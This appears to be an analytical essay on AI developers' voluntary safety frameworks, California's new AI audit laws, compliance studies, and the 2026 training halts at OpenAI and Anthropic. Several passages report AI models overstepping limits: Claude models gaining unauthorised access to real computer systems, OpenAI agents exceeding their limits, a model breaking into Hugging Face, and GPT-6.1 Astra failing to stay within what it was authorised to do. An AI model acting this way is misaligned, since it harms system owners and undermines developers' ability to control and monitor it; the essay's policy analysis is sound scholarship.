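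Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 813 offers an incentive instead. If someone sues a developer for harm, the fact that the developer had an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording does not specify how much a bad result should count, so a developer could be tempted to choose the easiest qualifying audit.

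California has therefore started with certifiers and does not yet have a common standard for them to apply. AB 1405 allows for this gap by requiring auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". An earlier version of SB 813 would have filled the gap. It provided for a state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard", according to the Assembly's committee analysis, but legislators removed both on 24 August, two weeks before the bill became law. Until somebody writes such a standard, an auditor assessing a developer under SB 53 will mostly have to use the developer's own framework.

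The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, welcomed those cuts but still opposed SB 813. It argued that California was creating official auditors before anyone knew what they should check, and that the international committee system, which had already produced more than 20 AI standards, should settle this. It also feared that companies would feel forced to buy voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. The group is right that the order is odd, but the existing committees' work doesn't yet fill the gap, since a court can learn very little about biological weapons from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI, one of the group's members, supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

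Newsom decided that the timetable was too slow, and on 18 September he ordered the agency to publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and to open the register later that year. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) adds that he asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on having these organisations verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments, and work inside the companies. Such verification would bring California closer to INPO's regular inspections, provided that developers had to accept it.

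### Speed and its cost

The best argument for leaving these matters to individual developers is that they can act faster than a standards body. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. In the three years after September 2023, Anthropic replaced its policy twice and made several smaller amendments. A committee that began work in 2023 might have published its first standard just as the tests in it became useless.

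A single developer can also promise more than a group will accept. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. The accord, which six companies had to accept, calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator and doesn't specify what access that person should have. Companies that help draft a standard will have to comply with it, so the least willing of them has a strong influence on the wording.

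The drawback is that each developer has its own rulebook. An auditor who has learned to apply OpenAI's thresholds has to start again with Google DeepMind's, and will have to relearn OpenAI's after the next revision. An insurer can't easily use compliance to set premiums because compliance means something different at each company. There is also no common standard of care that a careless developer could be found to have breached.

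Developers could avoid much of this problem by standardising the parts of their policies that don't depend on what the next model can do. Capability thresholds and tests may need to change every few months. Rules about who counts as an independent reviewer, how much notice a company must give before amending its policy, or how sure it must be that a model is below a threshold could last for years. SB 813 already requires the state to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If these groups agreed, for example, that a developer must treat a threshold as crossed unless it can put the chance that the model has crossed it below 5 per cent, each company could keep its own threshold and outsiders could still compare how cautiously companies applied them.

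## Whether the policies have changed what developers do

If developers agreed on how to handle doubt, outsiders could compare how cautious their policies are, but they still couldn't tell whether the policies make any difference. A developer can publish a demanding policy and ignore it, or keep every promise because it promised only what it was going to do anyway. Researchers have measured fairly well how much developers promise, and roughly whether they keep those promises, but there is only limited evidence on whether developers would have acted differently without the policies.

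### How much the texts promise

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve policies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Scores on each criterion run from 0 for no mention to 100 per cent for exemplary treatment. A company scores lower for writing that it "may" take a step than for writing that it "will". The table gives some of the results, in per cent.

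| Policy | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| Median of all twelve | 16 | 17 | 21 | 20 | 18 |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 47 | 39 | 54 | 75 | 54 |

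Anthropic's narrow lead over OpenAI comes entirely from governance, where it gets credit for its Responsible Scaling Officer and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI averages 33 per cent on the other three groups, and Anthropic 29. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the commitment to pause. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 per cent, and the researchers disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write its policy. Cohere came last with 8 per cent.

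Some of the lowest scores were for looking for new kinds of risk, where nine of the twelve companies scored zero and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent. OpenAI promised in the 2023 version of its framework to search continually for "unknown-unknowns", but Stelling and colleagues found no such commitment in the later one, so the low scores aren't simply due to the field being young. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 per cent. All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, a gap that became important when Anthropic redacted METR's assessment. On halting work when safeguards fall short, the best four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) scored only 50 per cent.

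Scores are low partly because the benchmark is what the researchers call aspirational. But companies could score much higher using only clauses that already exist. The last row of the table shows that a company that copied the best existing clause on every subject would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Some of those clauses may have been easy to write because the company didn't expect to use them. A company gives up little by promising to stop at a dangerous level of ability if its models are years away from it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company outside the five leading developers.

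The grades also depend on whether a company has made a commitment, regardless of how good it is. A company that sets a clear threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model gets the same credit as one that sets an appropriate one.

### Whether developers keep their promises

xAI's policy shows how a developer's text and conduct can drift apart. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and the final policy, published in August, no longer had them. xAI didn't break a rule by doing this, since a draft binds nobody. But it also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for reporting test results, although it had committed itself to sharing such results. In the final text it changed "would" to "may" in several places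 and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards.

A broader check is available for an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments on testing, security and openness that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. These pledges aren't conditional. Signatories were supposed to protect the weights of their most advanced unreleased models whether or not tests had shown those models to be dangerous.

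Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 judgements, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

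| Group | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, which signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| All sixteen | 53.3% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, and most got zero. The researchers give the average score for this commitment as 17 per cent in their summary and 23 per cent in their results. Palantir accounts for the whole difference, because they list it among the companies with zero in one place and give it full marks in another.

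A zero means the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a developer that guards its weights well has some reason not to describe how. The scoring could also be too generous, since several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they didn't make any. So the results are better evidence about what outsiders can check than about what companies do. Weight security, which nearly all the conditional policies also cover, is one of the hardest promises to verify.

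Anthropic has reported on its own compliance in more detail. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) lists the shortfalls the company found in its first year under the policy. Anthropic finished one set of evaluations three days late and was unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder tests. In some evaluations, it might also have got slightly better performance from its models by using standard techniques, such as asking a model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

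The last shortfall matters most, because a test that doesn't bring out a model's full ability can fail to show that the model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic judged that all the shortfalls posed "minimal risk" and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. It concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility, so part of its response to failing to follow some of its rules was to loosen them.

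Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list, since outsiders could hardly have found most of these problems. Few of the other companies' policies would lead to such a list. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit in the study by Stelling and colleagues. But Anthropic was assessing itself, in a year when its models were well below the thresholds and the policy required little that was expensive.

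### Compliance is not the same as effect

All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models can do. Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to do this even without a pledge, since describing a model's abilities also advertises it. They also suspect that the first companies to sign did better because their existing practices were already closer to the pledges. They could not tell whether any company acted differently because it signed.

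A high rate of compliance can therefore go with a very small effect. Suppose an undemanding policy calls for a safeguard on 100 occasions. The developer provides it on 90 of them, but would have done so on 85 without any policy. A stricter policy also applies 100 times, and the developer complies only 50 times, but would otherwise have acted just 10 times. The first developer has the better record, yet its policy changed five decisions and the stricter one changed 40. (The figures are invented.)

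Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without its policy. Indirect signs of a policy's effect include whether the developer acted when its own tests met the condition or only after an accident, whether its action matched the scope of the clause, and whether similar developers without the clause did the same. The halts of 2026 provide some evidence of each kind.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

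OpenAI's 2025 framework includes a more general duty in addition to the halt that applies until the company has specified safeguards for Critical capability. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI's safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk "during development, irrespective of deployment plans".

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and told the public the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, but let other work continue. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, while some training and evaluations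 had met the new requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, OpenAI began to release the model, which its *Safety overview* (2026) calls "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a restricted group. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports the company's warning that its safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. For developers who build products on the model, a flagged task stops.

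This conduct fits the general duty fairly well, although outsiders can't check whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough. It is harder to reconcile with the requirement to halt. If that clause applied from 7 August, OpenAI should have stopped all further development of Astra until it had specified a Critical standard, but some training continued.

Neither of OpenAI's August posts calls the controls it announced on 7 August a Critical standard, and in the second the company says that it still has to bring its safeguards together in a revised framework. This makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that those controls were the specification. It could also argue that the clause applied only once it had found that Astra was Critical, but then the duty to halt began two days before the release, on a date that OpenAI chose. The company took 25 days to move from doubt about Astra to a formal designation,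 though it applied extra controls in the meantime. A similar doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex had been enough for it to apply the higher rating.

The original 2023 framework would have been more difficult for OpenAI. Before releasing Astra, the company would have had to judge that its protections had lowered the risk by two grades, from critical to medium.

The clause may have changed what OpenAI did, whether or not the company followed it exactly. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, and the details in the post make it possible to partly separate them. Immediately after the break-in, weeks before the finding about Astra, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest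 models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. None of these steps was limited to models that might be Critical.

After the break-in, OpenAI required its new monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, was trained or evaluated with tools. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. It also put Astra's workloads under its strictest security controls because the model might be Critical, and applied the same controls to other cyber-related work. Astra had played no part in the break-in, so these additions are the best candidates for an effect of the Critical threshold. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of that used by the work it monitors.

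OpenAI might have been just as careful with Astra without the framework, because another of its models had broken into someone else's systems a few weeks earlier. The threshold probably had more influence on the company's decision to disclose the result. Because the framework defined a Critical level, OpenAI's staff had to ask whether Astra had reached it, and the company had a definite result to report. Without the framework, OpenAI probably would not have told the public about a dangerous ability in an unfinished model within a day of reaching that conclusion. The company may also have gained from the announcement, since customers could take a dangerous hacking ability as a sign that the model is very capable.

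### Halts that no threshold clearly required

Anthropic also interrupted its work in the summer of 2026. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking ability at the time, so no threshold clause required the pause.

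This is the nearest thing to a comparison case for Astra. OpenAI, which had a threshold for hacking ability, and Anthropic, a similar company without one, had similar accidents in the same summer, and both paused some of their training. So OpenAI might well have paused a good deal of its work even if it had never defined a Critical level. But two companies are too few to settle the matter, and Anthropic's staff had worked for years under a policy that led them to expect pauses, which may have made this one easier to accept.

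In September, after further incidents in which its agents went beyond their limits, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. The company said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported. That statement has the form of an if-then commitment, but OpenAI made it after the problem had appeared and gave no measurable condition for resuming.

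Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. If GPT-6.1 was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, the framework arguably did forbid its release, because it bars OpenAI from deploying such a model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. But a company might hold back an agent that exceeds its instructions anyway, because customers wouldn't want it.

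| Halt | What prompted it | Did a threshold clause require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops research runs with code execution or internet tools, July | Hugging Face break-in | Not clearly |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks stricter controls, August | Possible Critical capability | Yes, and arguably a fuller halt |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning and holds its largest run, August | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Not clearly |
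| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, summer | Unauthorised access by its own models | No |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, September | Agents exceeding their limits | Not clearly |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | The model's behaviour in internal tests | Possibly |

Most of these halts came after something had gone wrong. A conditional policy is supposed to make a developer stop earlier, when tests show that a model could cause serious harm but before it does. Only the restrictions on Astra clearly fit that description, and even they came soon after an accident involving a different model. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 before any reported harm from that model, but it did so because of how the model behaved, not because the model had reached a level of ability that OpenAI had set in advance.

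The halts weaken one excuse for leaving pause clauses out of a policy, because developers can evidently stop valuable work for weeks while their rivals continue. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it accepted them. But the halts were all far shorter than the years that Anthropic feared its old policy might require, so they provide little evidence of how a developer would behave when *G*, the gain from continuing, is much larger.

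### Safeguards built to a deadline

Defenders of the policies have better evidence in the safeguards that companies built. Anthropic describes its policy as "an internal forcing function", meaning that staff had to treat certain protections as requirements for launching a model. It says it developed its filters against chemical and biological weapons to comply with its third safety level, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. This account is believable because Anthropic set the standard before it had the technology to meet it, and because the filters use computing power without bringing in revenue of their own.

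OpenAI makes a similar claim. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it set out how it would strengthen its safeguards, expand testing and add security controls. It presents its response to Astra as another use of the same method.

Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that the policies caused it. A company might not survive the scandal if its chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon, so it has a reason to build filters even without a published policy. Anthropic kept its filters in February 2026 when it dropped the general commitment to pause that had backed them. This could mean that the policy had created a lasting practice or that Anthropic had wanted the filters all along.

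If developers with a policy build more filters than developers without one, the policy may not be the cause. Stelling and colleagues note that Alibaba and DeepSeek have neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework. But both companies also release the weights of many of their models, and anyone who runs such a model can leave out the developer's filters. Alibaba and DeepSeek would therefore have less reason to build filters, even if they cared as much about the danger as developers with policies do.

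A policy can also lead a company to build a safeguard sooner than it otherwise would have. Without a deadline, a team can easily put off work on filters until after the next launch. Earlier work on safeguards is the most plausible effect of the policies so far, and it depends on the company expecting to reach the threshold soon.

### Imitation and its limits

Anthropic had hoped to start a "race to the top", and it considers it a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI published the first version of its framework 90 days after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Some companies also introduced filters for content related to biological weapons, similar to Anthropic's.

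The order of events is consistent with other companies imitating Anthropic, but they had other reasons to act. METR and the British government were both promoting such policies in the autumn of 2023, and most of the remaining companies published theirs only after the Seoul summit. Anthropic's policy probably had the most influence on the form of later ones, and pressure from governments explains much of their spread.

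Companies can copy one another's exceptions too. OpenAI added its competitor clause six months after Anthropic had widened its own exception for careless rivals. In September 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind revised its framework to let it justify a release partly on the grounds that the model added little to the risk from competitors. The same revision replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed an example in which about twice the 2020 to 2024 rate counted as dangerous acceleration of AI research.

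There is no proof that any of these companies copied the others' exceptions, since each faced the same competition and could have thought of the clause itself. The same is true of the original policies. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of the original commitments because of their dates has to give equal weight to the dates of the exceptions.

### Laws modelled on the policies

Anthropic also credits the voluntary policies with informing SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code of practice. The claim is well supported for California, whose legislature openly drew on the companies' frameworks. This influence on legislation is probably the policies' most lasting effect, since SB 53 requires the developers it covers to keep publishing a framework even if they no longer want to.

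Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current texts are better suited to helping companies experiment with risk management than to letting outsiders hold them to account, even though legislators increasingly use them for the second purpose. Rost calls voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six he compares, but includes them because they are what actually governs the most capable systems.

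The laws also make it harder to measure what a policy achieves by itself. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra under a policy it had written voluntarily, but California's attorney general could have sued the company if it had ignored that policy.
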